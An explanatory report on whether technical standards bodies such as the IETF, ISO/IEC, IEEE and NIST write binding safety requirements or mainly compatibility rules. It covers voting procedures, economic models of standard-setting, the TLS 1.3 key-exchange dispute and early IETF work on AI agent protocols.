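# Technical standards bodies: do they produce safety requirements or mainly interoperability?

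## What standards are, who writes them and what counts as a safety requirement

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets down rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Standards fix the width of railway track, the pins on a plug and the format of an email address. A standards body writes these documents through a fixed procedure. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols by which computers on the internet exchange data. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes many standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the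 US Department of Commerce, does not work by consensus among members, but much of the technical world follows its documents too.

According to NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), a central purpose of standards is to facilitate "safety, interoperability, and competition". Interoperability means that products from different makers work together, and few people dispute that standards bodies deliver it. It is less clear how often they have produced safety requirements, meaning rules that stop makers from selling dangerous products.

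The answer matters for AI because governments have begun to leave the details of AI safety to standards. Roberts and Ziosi write in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that companies following standards from the European organisations CEN and CENELEC will be presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that many of those standards derive from ISO/IEC texts. The content of the standards therefore determines whether the laws that rely on them gain firm limits or just vocabulary and paperwork. Companies have been slower to adopt AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic and Infosys among the early users of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, but the 50 experts on AI standards they interviewed described such take-up as the exception.

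### Requirements and guidance

The sentences in a standard are either requirements or guidance. A product or organisation must meet the requirements before its owner can truthfully claim conformity. ISO/IEC's *Verbal forms for the expression of provisions* (2011), an annex to the drafting rules, reserves "shall" for requirements "from which no deviation is permitted". It also advises against using "must", so that readers don't mistake a requirement of the standard for a legal duty.

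The IETF, by contrast, prints MUST in capitals in its published documents, called RFCs (Requests for Comments). *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines MUST and SHALL as absolute requirements, SHOULD as a recommendation that can be set aside for a good reason, and MAY as truly optional. It allows the strong terms only where products need the rule to work together, or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. Its example is a limit on retransmissions, since a computer that resends lost data too often can clog the network for everyone else. The IETF's drafting rules have therefore allowed requirements for both compatibility and the prevention of harm since 1997.

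Some documents published by standards bodies contain no requirements. The Directives that govern ISO and IEC committees (ISO/IEC, 2026) limit a Technical Report to information, excluding requirements, recommendations and permissions. Roberts and Ziosi list ISO/IEC TR 5469, on the functional safety of AI systems, among standards that address safety directly, but it is a Technical Report, so it has no requirements to conform to.

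Even a "shall" binds only those who choose to claim conformity, unless a law or a contract obliges them to.

### Four kinds of standard

A compatibility standard lets products from different makers work together. Roberts and Ziosi use the usual example of railway gauge, where a train built for one track width cannot run on another. They find little demand for such standards in AI, since one company's model rarely has to work with another's.

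A product safety standard limits the harm a product may do. A bicycle helmet standard, for instance, caps the shock that reaches the head when a tester drops the helmet onto an anvil. *Types of standards*, a list from Estonia's national standards body, EVS, defines a product standard more broadly, as one that sets the requirements that establish a product's fitness for purpose. Those requirements need not concern safety, since a pen can be unfit for its purpose without endangering anybody.

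A test method describes how to measure a property but does not always set a pass limit, the value at which a product passes or fails. For example, the procedure for finding a sunscreen's protection factor specifies how much cream to apply and how to read the skin's response, but it sets no minimum, so a sunscreen with a factor of 6 does not fail. A method without a pass limit can keep a product off the market only if a limit is set elsewhere.

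A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. The best known is ISO 9001, on quality management. A bakery that follows it writes down its procedures, checks that staff keep to them and corrects mistakes, but the standard does not limit what the bread may contain.

One document can mix these kinds, and people often speak of "standards" as if they were all alike. ISO and IEC have objected to this. Their *Strategic principles for future IEC and ISO standardization in industrial automation* (2006) gives an example of two documents with little in common: a standard that eases business and a standard that defines safety requirements.

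### Safety and security

Safety means that a product does no harm, and security means that an attacker cannot make it do harm. A gas boiler that leaks because a seal has aged has failed on safety, while one that leaks because an intruder reached its controls over the internet has failed on security. The two call for different evidence. Engineers can measure how fast seals age, and a thousand trials are good evidence about the next boiler. Trials are weaker evidence against an attacker, who looks for the case they left out, and a new technique can defeat a design that has held for ten years. Safety requirements can therefore often state a tolerable failure rate, while security requirements more often prescribe a mechanism, typically one that experts have long tried and failed to break.

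AI systems can have both safety and security failures. A medical chatbot fails on safety when it gets a dose wrong, and on security when a user tricks it into explaining how to make a poison. Several of the best examples from the four bodies concern security, especially encryption. They belong in an account of safety requirements because attackers harm the people they rob or spy on.

### How each body makes a document

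At the IETF, a document starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may post and which lapses after six months unless somebody updates it. A working group on a single topic, open to anyone, revises the draft until its chair judges that there is rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the chair should not decide this by counting heads. The group must give an objection a real answer but need not give way to it, and Resnick argues that five people in favour might still make a rough consensus against a hundred opposed. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal, partly to remind everyone that it is not a vote. The draft then goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), whose area directors each oversee part of the IETF's work. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft replacement for the IETF's 1996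 rulebook, describes a last call of at least two weeks, during which anyone may comment. The directors do vote, and under the procedure that the IESG (2025) published, a standards document needs at least one Yes, a Yes or No Objection from two-thirds of the directors who have no conflict of interest, and no open Discuss. A single director can block a document with a Discuss, but if the document comes back to a second meeting and no other director supports the Discuss, it passes.

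An IETF standard starts as an RFC with the status of Proposed Standard, which usually requires no working implementation. Salz and Bradner list the criteria for advancing to Internet Standard, none of which concerns harm: at least two independent implementations that interoperate and are in wide use, no known errors that would break interoperation, no unused features that add much complexity, and evidence that any necessary patents can be licensed.

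Each country takes part in ISO and IEC through one national body, and the bodies that take an active part in a committee are its P-members (participating members). A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts. A working group writes a draft, and the committee circulates it for comment until its chair finds consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition is sustained, and sustained opposition does not amount to a veto. All national bodies then vote on the enquiry draft over twelve weeks and on the final draft over six. (A committee can skip the final vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes.) Each vote requires two-thirds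 of the P-members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months lapses, unless the committee obtains its single extension of up to a year. These rules cover SC 42. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told committees that a single edition of the Directives would take effect on 5 October 2026 and replace the separate supplements, including JTC 1's.

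When only P-members vote, a draft in effect needs three-quarters of the votes to satisfy both rules. If twenty vote in favour and ten against, the draft meets the two-thirds rule but fails because a third of all votes are against it, more than the quarter allowed.

An IEEE standard begins with a project authorisation request. Under the IEEE Standards Association's *Standards Board Bylaws*, the Standards Board must approve the request, which then lasts four years. A working group of individuals, or in some projects of companies and other organisations, writes the draft, and a separate balloting group votes on it. Under the association's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, at least 75% of the balloting group must return a ballot, abstentions must stay below 30% of the returns, and at least 75% of those who vote for or against must approve. Votes against are included in the approval percentage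 only if they come with comments. If eighty people in a group of a hundred reply and ten of them abstain, fifty-three approvals out of seventy are enough to approve the draft. The first ballot runs for at least 30 days, alongside a 60-day public review. Substantive changes and unresolved objections go back to the voters in further rounds, and the Standards Board then gives final approval by a vote of 75% of its members present.

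No interest category, such as producers or users, may fill more than a third of an IEEE balloting group. This limit is meant to ensure balance, and it prevents producers from passing a standard by themselves, but they can still block one. If producers hold a full third of the seats and all vote against a standard, approval cannot exceed 67%, and the standard will fail unless the Standards Board rules that they are dominating the process and merges their votes, as the bylaws allow.

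NIST does not put its documents to an outside vote. It writes a draft, publishes it for comment, revises it and issues the result. Its 2024 plan for AI standards followed this process. NIST asked for information in December 2023, received more than 65 comments on AI standards, held listening sessions, and released a public draft in April 2024. The draft drew 57 comments. NIST revised it in light of those comments and a discussion with a consortium attached to its AI Safety Institute, and the agency's own editorial board approved the final text on 25 July 2024, about seven months after the first request. Comparing this with ISO's 36 months makes NIST look faster than it is, since a plan contains no requirements to dispute. Without a vote, companies can object in the comments but cannot outvote NIST, and nobody can outvote it if it decides to leave out a limit.

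### A four-part test

Plenty of documents with "safety" in the title constrain nobody. A requirement counts as a demanding safety requirement if it meets four conditions:

1. It names a harm.
2. It sets a limit that the maker cannot choose.
3. It comes with a check.
4. It would fail some product that its maker wanted to sell.

The harm can be an injury, a theft or a loss of privacy, but it must affect somebody and be more than the inconvenience of incompatible products. The limit can be a number, a flat prohibition or a compulsory mechanism. A sentence such as "the organisation shall determine its acceptable level of risk" does not qualify, because a careless organisation can meet it by accepting a high level of risk. The maker can carry out the check itself, provided that another competent person who repeated it would reach the same verdict.

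The last condition is the hardest to apply and the easiest to dispute. Applying it requires knowing which products makers redesigned or withdrew, and who objected while the committee was drafting. It is fairest to judge a standard as of its adoption, since a limit that excluded half the market when it appeared may exclude nothing twenty years later. Good standards that only write down what careful makers already do can fail this condition. They are still useful, because they stop a newcomer from undercutting everyone else with a shoddier product, but they are poor evidence that a body can impose a limit on members who do not want it, which is the ability in question for AI.

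Passing the test does not show that a limit sits at the right level, or that many makers follow it. Those are separate matters.

The requirement for the shape of a plug is strict, and it is about compatibility. The standard gives the length, width and spacing of the pins in millimetres, so the maker has no choice about the limit. An inspector can check the pins in seconds with a gauge, and a plug with different pins would fail. But the requirement does not specify a harm that it is meant to prevent. Pins a millimetre further apart would work just as well if every socket matched, and the chosen figure is useful only because everybody uses it.

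A real plug standard can contain both kinds of requirement. British plugs have insulating sleeves on the live and neutral pins, so that a finger behind a half-inserted plug touches plastic instead of live metal. The same standard also sets the pin spacing, but only the rule for the sleeves names a harm. The test therefore applies to single requirements, and anyone who classifies a whole standard has to say which requirements the classification is based on.

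Safety standards for appliances also limit leakage current, the small current that always escapes from live parts towards the casing because no insulation is perfect. If the earth connection is broken, that current can flow through whoever touches the casing. A very small current is imperceptible, but at roughly ten milliamperes the hand muscles can clamp so that the person cannot let go, and larger currents can stop the heart. The limits therefore range from a fraction of a milliampere to a few milliamperes, depending on the type of appliance. To check the leakage, a tester runs the appliance at slightly above its rated voltage and measures the current through a circuit that imitates the electrical resistance of a human body.

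The limit meets all four conditions. The harm is electric shock, the standard sets the figure, and any competent laboratory can repeat the measurement. The limit also restricts how makers design their products. Many appliances contain a filter that keeps electrical noise off the mains, and some filter components pass current to the earthed casing by design. If a bigger filter would exceed the limit, the maker has to reduce a motor's electrical noise another way.

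Small edits would stop this from being a safety requirement. Without the numerical limit, the clause would be a test method, which gives an accurate reading for a lethal appliance and a harmless one alike. If the measuring circuit were also removed, and the clause instead said that the maker shall assess the risk of leakage and keep a record of the assessment, it would belong in a management-system standard. Both edited versions would still contain the word "shall" and concern electric shock.

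## Why compatibility is easier to agree on than safety

Any competent committee could draft a limit on leakage current, but its members might not vote for it, because it costs manufacturers money while the people it protects from shocks are strangers to them. The spacing of plug pins doesn't raise this problem. The usual explanation comes from economics and needs only simple arithmetic.

### Two games

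Suppose two firms must each choose connector A or B. If they choose differently, their customers cannot combine their products, and each firm earns 2. If they match, each earns 6, plus 1 more if they settle on the connector it prefers. The first firm prefers A because it has already tooled up for it, and the second prefers B. Either would rather earn 6 with the other's connector than 2 with its own, so a committee only has to pick one. Once it has, no firm gains by departing from the choice, so the standard needs no inspectors. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) uses a game of this form to describe the choice of a compatibility standard.

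Suppose a lorry maker can fit a device that brakes before the lorry hits the car in front. The device costs the maker 3. Hauliers will pay 1 more for the lorry because they save on repairs, and people in other cars avoid injuries worth 10. Society would gain 8 (10 plus 1, less 3), but the maker would lose 2, so it leaves the device out. Its competitors leave it out for the same reason. If a committee made up of these makers, without the people in the cars, considers making the device compulsory, each member has a reason to vote against it, because each would lose 2 per lorry.

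Liability can reverse the decision. If the maker expects courts to charge it 4 for every lorry sold without the device, it fits the device, because that costs only 2. Any expected liability above 2 is enough, even if it is less than the full harm of 10.

Makers can also gain from each other's safety. Suppose each of ten makers can fit a safety device that costs it 3 and earns it 1. Each device also spares the trade some bad publicity, which is worth 0.5 to each of the other nine makers. If all ten fit the device, each ends up 2.5 ahead. But a maker that quietly drops it while the others keep it ends up 4.5 ahead, so every maker wants the standard but would gain by ignoring it.

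Abbott and Snidal, in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, treat harm to others as a Prisoners' Dilemma and network standards as a coordination game. The practical difference is enforcement, since a safety standard breaks down unless somebody checks on the makers and penalises those that cheat. Roberts and Ziosi write that industry develops standards for interconnection with little prompting, while standards against harm to others typically need pressure from regulators, customers or concern for reputation.

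### Committees, markets and delay

Picking one connector is simple in principle, but two firms still have to decide whose design to use. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, modelled two ways of deciding. In a committee, the firms talk before either commits, and each can hold out for its own design until the other gives way. In a market, either firm can commit at any time by launching its product. This settles the choice quickly if the other firm follows, but if both launch at once, they are left with incompatible products.

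The committee was slower but more likely to end in a match, and it did better overall even after Farrell and Saloner counted the value of speed. A mixture, in which the firms negotiate but either may break off and launch, did better still, presumably because a launch ends a deadlock. In Farrell and Simcoe's later theoretical paper, *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, a neutral party with no special knowledge also improves the outcome just by being allowed to break deadlocks.

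These models don't show how long real committees hold out. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) measured this at the IETF, which was a good test because its membership changed quickly. The share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001, as the internet turned from a research network into a business. If commercial stakes cause delay, standards should have slowed down most in the working groups that companies joined in the greatest numbers.

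Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that went to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. For each one he calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on the group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net during the previous year. Companies may be drawn to groups with difficult technical problems, which would be slow anyway. To separate this ordinary delay from delay caused by conflict, Simcoe used the IETF's informational and experimental RFCs, which pass through the same review without becoming standards. Companies have little reason to obstruct these documents because their products don't lose out when one is published, but a slow chair or a hard problem should delay them as much as standards. He used them to estimate the ordinary delay and attributed the rest to conflict.

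Each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. A 30-point rise therefore added about eight months, which is large given that the average standard took a little over two years. The estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares only documents from the same working group, and to 4.2 days when he drops the comparison documents and looks at standards alone.

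The estimate rises to 12.3 days when he allows for the possibility that authors got contested standards published by switching them to informational documents. To detect this, he counted capitalised key words, such as MUST and SHOULD, in the first version of each draft, since an author who writes MUST probably intends a standard. The effect has the same direction in all of these checks, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about three.

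The delays were also longest in the groups working on applications and transport, where new standards affected companies' own products, and there was little effect on low-level protocols that were already settled. This pattern fits the argument. In one group, Microsoft and AOL both submitted proposals for instant messaging while competing for its users.

Commercial interest therefore slowed agreement on compatibility, but every company in those groups still wanted some standard. The lorry makers don't want one, because each year without agreement saves every member 2 per lorry. A procedure that relies on members tiring of the argument works badly for safety because firms make money by holding out, whereas in the connector game holding out costs them money.

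### Four pairs of safety standards

If the argument is right, private bodies will write weak safety standards or none, and governments will have to write the strong ones. *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit 1990) checked this against four cases in which an American private body and a federal agency had both set safety standards in the same area. The private bodies were the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), the testing company Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and a committee working under the American Gas Association.

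Cheit reviewed the records, interviewed participants and sorted the eight standards into three groups. A standard counted as reasonable if there was credible evidence that it had some real benefit, at a cost not far out of proportion to that benefit.

| Area | Private standard | Government rule | Which demanded more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain elevators | NFPA: too lax | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA): reasonable | Government |
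| Fire safety on aircraft | NFPA: too strict | Federal Aviation Administration: too strict | Private, on hand-held extinguishers |
| Gas space heaters | Gas Association committee: reasonable | Consumer Product Safety Commission: reasonable | Government, on an oxygen sensor |
| Woodstoves | UL: reasonable | Consumer Product Safety Commission: too strict | Private on construction, government on labels |

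The government rules were generally stricter, which fits the argument. But only one of the four private standards was too lax, and one was too strict.

The lax standard, for grain elevators, closely matches the lorry example. Grain dust can explode, and the best protection is to keep the elevator clean. The NFPA's standard applied only to elevators built after its adoption, which Cheit put at a few percent of the total at most, and most of its advice on cleaning was vague or in a non-binding appendix. A series of explosions in 1977 changed little. OSHA's rule covered existing elevators and required operators to act when dust reached a set level. One NFPA committee member agreed with applying even the vague cleaning rules to old elevators but did not want to be on record as requiring it, saying "Let OSHA do it."

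Gas heaters were a mixed case. One company had begun selling heaters with an oxygen depletion sensor, a cheap protection against carbon monoxide poisoning. The private committee called the technology unproven and made it optional. Members also said that requiring a part made by only one European firm would break antitrust law, but Cheit thought this fear was exaggerated and found that most of them were more worried about putting American companies at a disadvantage. The committee required the sensor only after the government had done so. Yet it had tightened its other requirements so much that an entire type of heater, the small porcelain model for bathrooms, could no longer pass. This meets the last condition of the four-part test, because manufacturers had been selling those heaters and wanted to continue.

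The aircraft standard contradicts the argument. The engineers who drafted it never explicitly discussed costs, and NFPA officials admitted privately that nobody could justify it economically. Cheit's explanation is that committee members are employees who don't always share their firm's views. The airline's representative came from its engineering and safety department and sometimes took positions that his superiors opposed. Airlines don't send accountants to meetings about fire extinguishers, and an accountant from the same airline would probably have voted differently.

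Cheit's four pairs are a small sample, and they come from areas where a private body and an agency had both decided to act, which leaves out hazards that everyone ignored. Cheit also had no reliable figures for most of the benefits. UL's own engineers write its standards and seek outside consensus only later, so its record is better evidence of what an independent testing company can do than of what a committee of competitors will agree to.

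### When firms want a safety rule

The argument does not hold everywhere, because private bodies write many safety standards. Some other factor must change the incentives where they do. Farrell and Simcoe estimate that about 43% of American National Standards in 2006 dealt with compatibility, and much of the rest with safety and measuring performance. By Cheit's count, UL had more than five hundred safety standards in force, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted about a dozen since 1973.

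Liability can give makers a reason to accept safety requirements, as it did in the lorry example, but it can also give them a reason to resist. Members of the heater committee worried that if a sensor failed, a court would blame the maker for an injury that it would previously have blamed on the customer. Suppose the lorry maker likewise expects to pay 3 for the times its braking device fails. That raises the cost of fitting the device from 2 to 5, while going without still costs 4, so the maker leaves it out. Stricter standards can also make old products look defective in court. For this reason, UL officials privately admitted, they were reluctant to improve the standard for metal chimneys, since hundreds of thousands of older ones were still in use.

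Insurers have a simpler interest because they pay for the accidents. Their representatives pressed UL to raise its requirements for the same chimneys. Makers of dust-control equipment argued for cleaner grain elevators, which was good for both safety and their own sales.

Large buyers can insist on a standard if someone competent has checked the product for them. The retailer J. C. Penney wrote private safety standards into its purchase orders, and gas utilities generally refused to install appliances that the American Gas Association's laboratories had not certified. UL inspected producers at least four times a year, which made its label credible. In the lorry example, buyers like these could raise the maker's return from 1 to above 3, and the maker would then fit the device without any threat from the courts. But buyers mostly pay to protect themselves, and it is harder to find one who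 will pay to protect other people, such as those in the other car. AI poses an additional problem, according to Roberts and Ziosi, because companies in every sector use the same models, so no single customer has as much power over developers as a dominant retailer has over its suppliers.

Fear of regulation is the motive people mention most often. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, describe private rule-making in general as taking place under a standing threat of state intervention. For example, if manufacturers see an even chance of a government rule that would cost them 6, a voluntary standard that costs 2 and prevents the rule saves them 1 on average. Cheit found the motive weaker than its reputation suggests. It was dominant only in the case of gas heaters, and even there the committee resisted the sensor that the government obviously wanted. The grain committee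 knew that OSHA regulation was coming and seemed resigned to it. Most private standards also predate any government interest, so the threat of regulation can't explain why they exist.

A shared reputation gives firms a reason to want a rule that binds their rivals, as with the ten lorry makers. Airlines may be the best example, since few industries have customers as frightened as theirs. Many airlines favoured government safety rules, and often preferred to be told which precautions to take rather than decide for themselves.

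### When compatibility is a fight

The connector game was easy because the prize for winning was only 1. If the prize were 10, both firms would still prefer a match to a mismatch, but each would have good reason to hold out for its own design. Farrell and Simcoe list several things that raise the prize: patents in the chosen design, a head start in building it, or many existing customers. The rival video discs Blu-ray and HD-DVD had separate industry forums, each promoting its own format, and pressure from the film studios helped settle the matter. Makers of 56K modems also fought over two designs, which seems to have delayed purchases, and then agreed on a compromise containing parts of both.

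Sometimes a firm prefers to stay incompatible. If the first firm already has most of the customers, it might earn 8 by staying incompatible and only 6 by matching, because a common connector would let those customers leave. Nintendo was in roughly this position when Atari built a converter so that its own users could play Nintendo games. Nintendo blocked the converter by asserting its rights over an encryption chip in the cartridges. A committee can't solve this problem by picking a connector, just as it can't get the lorry makers to accept a loss voluntarily.

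Agreement on a rule depends on whether the firms that bear its cost would rather have it than not. They usually want compatibility rules but less often want safety rules. Some rules serve both purposes. Two computers can encrypt their traffic only if they support a common method, which is one reason the IETF's security requirements are less of an exception than they appear.

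## The IETF: mandatory security in internet protocols

The internet's early protocols did not encrypt the data they carried. Telnet, which people used to log in to distant machines, sent passwords as plain text, so anyone who controlled a machine along the route could read them. The IETF, which first met in 1986, took over such protocols and for years judged new ones mainly by whether they interoperated.

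An argument about American export law changed this. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of strong encryption, so software companies sold weakened "export-grade" versions abroad, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that an attacker could try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations and two larger computers.

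In April 1995 the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) asked an IETF meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, whether IETF standards should support export-grade encryption. Schiller (2002), in RFC 3365, *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols*, reports an overwhelming consensus for using the best security available, regardless of national policies. Participants call this the Danvers Doctrine. RFC 3365 turned it into a general rule that IETF standard protocols MUST use appropriate strong security mechanisms.

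Under the doctrine, export editions of browsers could not conform to the first version of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. That version, published in 1999, required products to include a strong cipher that the export editions lacked. But it also listed export-grade ciphers as options, and many makers kept them long after the law had changed. In 2015 researchers used the FREAK attack to show that an attacker on the network could make some browsers and servers fall back to a 512-bit key, which anyone could break with about a hundred dollars' worth of rented computing.

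Some designers objected that their protocols would run only on protected private networks. Schiller replied that applications built on internet protocols end up on the open internet even when nobody planned it, and by then it is too late to add security. The rule does not always require messages to be secret. In Schiller's example of a building's heating controls, an instruction to open a vent can be sent openly, but the system must check that it is genuine.

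Schiller's rule left designers to decide which mechanisms were "appropriate", but they must defend that choice in the Security Considerations section that every RFC must contain. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, RFC 3552, 2003) requires authors to list the attacks they leave out of scope, and why, and then the attacks in scope, separating those the protocol resists from those it does not. They must consider at least eavesdropping, replayed messages, inserted, deleted or altered messages, and an attacker who sits between the two sides and impersonates each to the other. An author can meet the requirement on eavesdropping by admitting that the protocol is open to it, but reviewers can then object, and a security area director can hold up the document with a Discuss.

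The third document, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258, 2014) by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig, followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance. It records the IETF's consensus that widespread monitoring is a technical attack, whether by spies, criminals or advertisers. Protocol designers should make such monitoring harder where they can and must be ready to explain how they took it into account, but the document requires no particular mechanism. It also warns that making networks unmanageable to hinder monitoring would be unacceptable, a concern that network operators soon had reason to raise.

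### The limits of a MUST

In a section headed "MUST is for Implementors", Schiller's RFC 3365 requires software makers to build in strong security but lets whoever runs the software switch it off. Schiller thought this reasonable because some networks are isolated and encryption can slow them down. A hospital can therefore use a conforming product to send patient records unencrypted.

Attempts to go further have had mixed results. The IETF working group that developed HTTP/2, the 2015 revision of the web's main protocol, could not agree to require encryption. The makers of the main browsers then imposed the requirement on most of the web by supporting HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections. QUIC, a newer transport protocol that the IETF published in 2021, has TLS 1.3 built in, so operators cannot turn encryption off.

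The IETF also does not test or certify products, or penalize makers that ignore a MUST. For years it required every device using IPv6, the current version of the internet's addressing system, to support a security protocol called IPsec, but many makers shipped devices without it. In 2011 the IETF changed the MUST to a SHOULD, partly because small devices struggled with IPsec and applications often had other protection, such as TLS.

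Promotion to Internet Standard does not test security either, since two programs that both accept a 40-bit key can still meet the rule on interoperating implementations. Security experts review a document before it is first published, and the depth of their review depends on who volunteers. The TLS 1.3 working group invited academic cryptographers to analyse its drafts, though no IETF rule required this. One team used an automated prover to find that an attacker could impersonate a user under a proposed login feature, and the group fixed the flaw.

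### The dispute over TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3 is the clearest case of the IETF refusing something paying customers wanted. The dispute was over how a browser and a server agree on a secret key at the start of a connection.

Earlier versions of TLS allowed a method called static RSA. The server has a public key that it shows to everyone and a private key that it keeps secret. The browser picks a random secret, encrypts it with the public key and sends it, and only the holder of the private key can recover it. The server uses the same pair of keys for every connection, often for a year or more, so somebody who records the traffic and later steals the private key can read all of it.

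The alternative is Diffie-Hellman key exchange with fresh ("ephemeral") private numbers for each connection. Suppose both sides publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The browser secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23, and sends the remainder, 8. The server secretly picks 15 and sends 19, calculated the same way. The browser then raises 19 to the power 6, the server raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 to get the same remainder, 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19 but neither private number. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out the private numbers from the ones sent.

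Both sides then delete their private numbers. The server still uses its long-lived key to prove its identity, but someone who steals that key later cannot use it to decrypt recordings of old sessions. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy.

In March 2014 the TLS working group agreed to remove static RSA from the next version. This was a serious problem for large banks. Many banks copied the traffic inside their data centres to separate machines, which held the servers' private keys and decrypted the copies. Staff used the decrypted traffic to trace faults, detect fraud and look for intruders without slowing the live connections. Without static RSA, every connection uses fresh keys, so a server's private key can't decrypt the copies. A bank would have to collect keys or logs from every server, or route traffic through extra machines that decrypt and re-encrypt it. Both options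 cost money and add points of failure.

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology arm of an American trade association for financial companies, asked the working group on its mailing list to keep static RSA. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson flatly rejected the request and pointed out that the group had removed the method from the draft about a dozen versions earlier. Others noted that banks could keep using TLS 1.2 inside their own networks.

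The operators' supporters then tried to get the same result without RSA. In 2017 Matthew Green, former IETF chair Russ Housley and three co-authors proposed letting a data-centre server reuse one Diffie-Hellman number for a period and give a copy to the monitoring machines. Nothing in the messages would change, so a browser could not tell from a single connection that a third party could read it. Opponents answered that nothing would confine the method to data centres and that governments could demand it. They also cited an IETF policy from 2000 against considering requirements for wiretapping. At the July 2017 meeting the chairs found the room split.

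Housley and Ralph Droms then proposed a revised version in which the browser had to consent openly. Opponents replied that a network could block browsers that did not consent. In March 2018 the chairs again found no consensus and ended the discussion. The IESG approved TLS 1.3 that month, and the IETF published it in August.

The working group did change the protocol for compatibility. Tests had shown that some network equipment dropped connections in the new format, so the group made the opening messages resemble those of TLS 1.2. It did not change the key exchange.

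The operators then turned to ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, which published a variant called Enterprise TLS in late 2018. The server reuses its Diffie-Hellman number in this variant, and unmodified TLS 1.3 browsers can still connect to it. The IETF's leaders objected to the name, and in 2019 ETSI renamed the variant Enterprise Transport Security. It also has an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws because it lacks forward secrecy.

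The IETF kept the operators' method out of TLS 1.3 but could not stop them from using it. Two circumstances made it easier to refuse. Rough consensus favours whatever is already in the draft, and the draft no longer contained static RSA when the banks objected, so they needed agreement to put it back. If static RSA had still been in the draft in 2016, a proposal to remove it against the same opposition might also have failed to reach consensus. Browser makers also had little to lose, since the cost fell mostly on banks and makers of monitoring equipment, whereas the lorry makers in the earlier example would have had to vote for a cost to themselves.

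### Protocols for AI agents

Since late 2025, a growing group of IETF participants has worked on AI agents, programs that use AI models to carry out tasks for people. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an IETF blog post by an organiser of an early side meeting, lists open questions, including how agents find one another, how to control permissions, and how to keep humans in the loop. In the post's example, an agent books a restaurant, and the customer confirms the seating and any payment. The organiser also wondered whether standards would lead to prompt fatigue, where people get so many approval requests that they stop reading them.

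In March 2026, participants surveyed existing efforts in a session described in the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. The main attempt to start a working group, called agentproto, took place in Vienna on 23 July. Krishnan (2026) had requested that session in *Agent Communication Protocols* so that "tools and agents can be provided by multiple vendors". None of the nine proponents came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Two protocols already served much of this purpose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. The Linux Foundation hosts both.

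The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records that the chairs asked the room eight questions. The results are not binding, because the IETF settles consensus on its mailing lists.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
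| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Will you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The attendees wanted interoperability before they had settled what the group should do. Three-quarters of those who voted yes or no wanted a group with this charter, although a slightly larger share had just rejected the charter's scope. Only 42 people said they would implement the result, which matters because the IETF promotes a standard only after two independent implementations.

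Most of the argument over scope was about the design of the protocol. Some speakers wanted a smaller task, and one asked why MCP and A2A developers would rebuild on a new IETF layer. Others raised points about control. Pamela Dingle warned that a session is easy to start and hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available. Naveed Ihsanullah asked whether anything would record who was responsible for an agent after its credentials expired. Stephen Farrell, who had co-written RFC 7258, was concerned that nobody had shown agents could pass complicated permissions around safely.

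The draft charter put "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope. Altanai Bisht objected that the protocol could at least carry signals that help applications detect misuse. Krishnan expected the OAuth working group to write the rules on what an agent may do. OAuth is the IETF's system for giving one service limited access to another without sharing a password. Krishnan's session request does mention access tokens with "behavior-driven scopes", meaning permissions tied to the particular operations a user has allowed.

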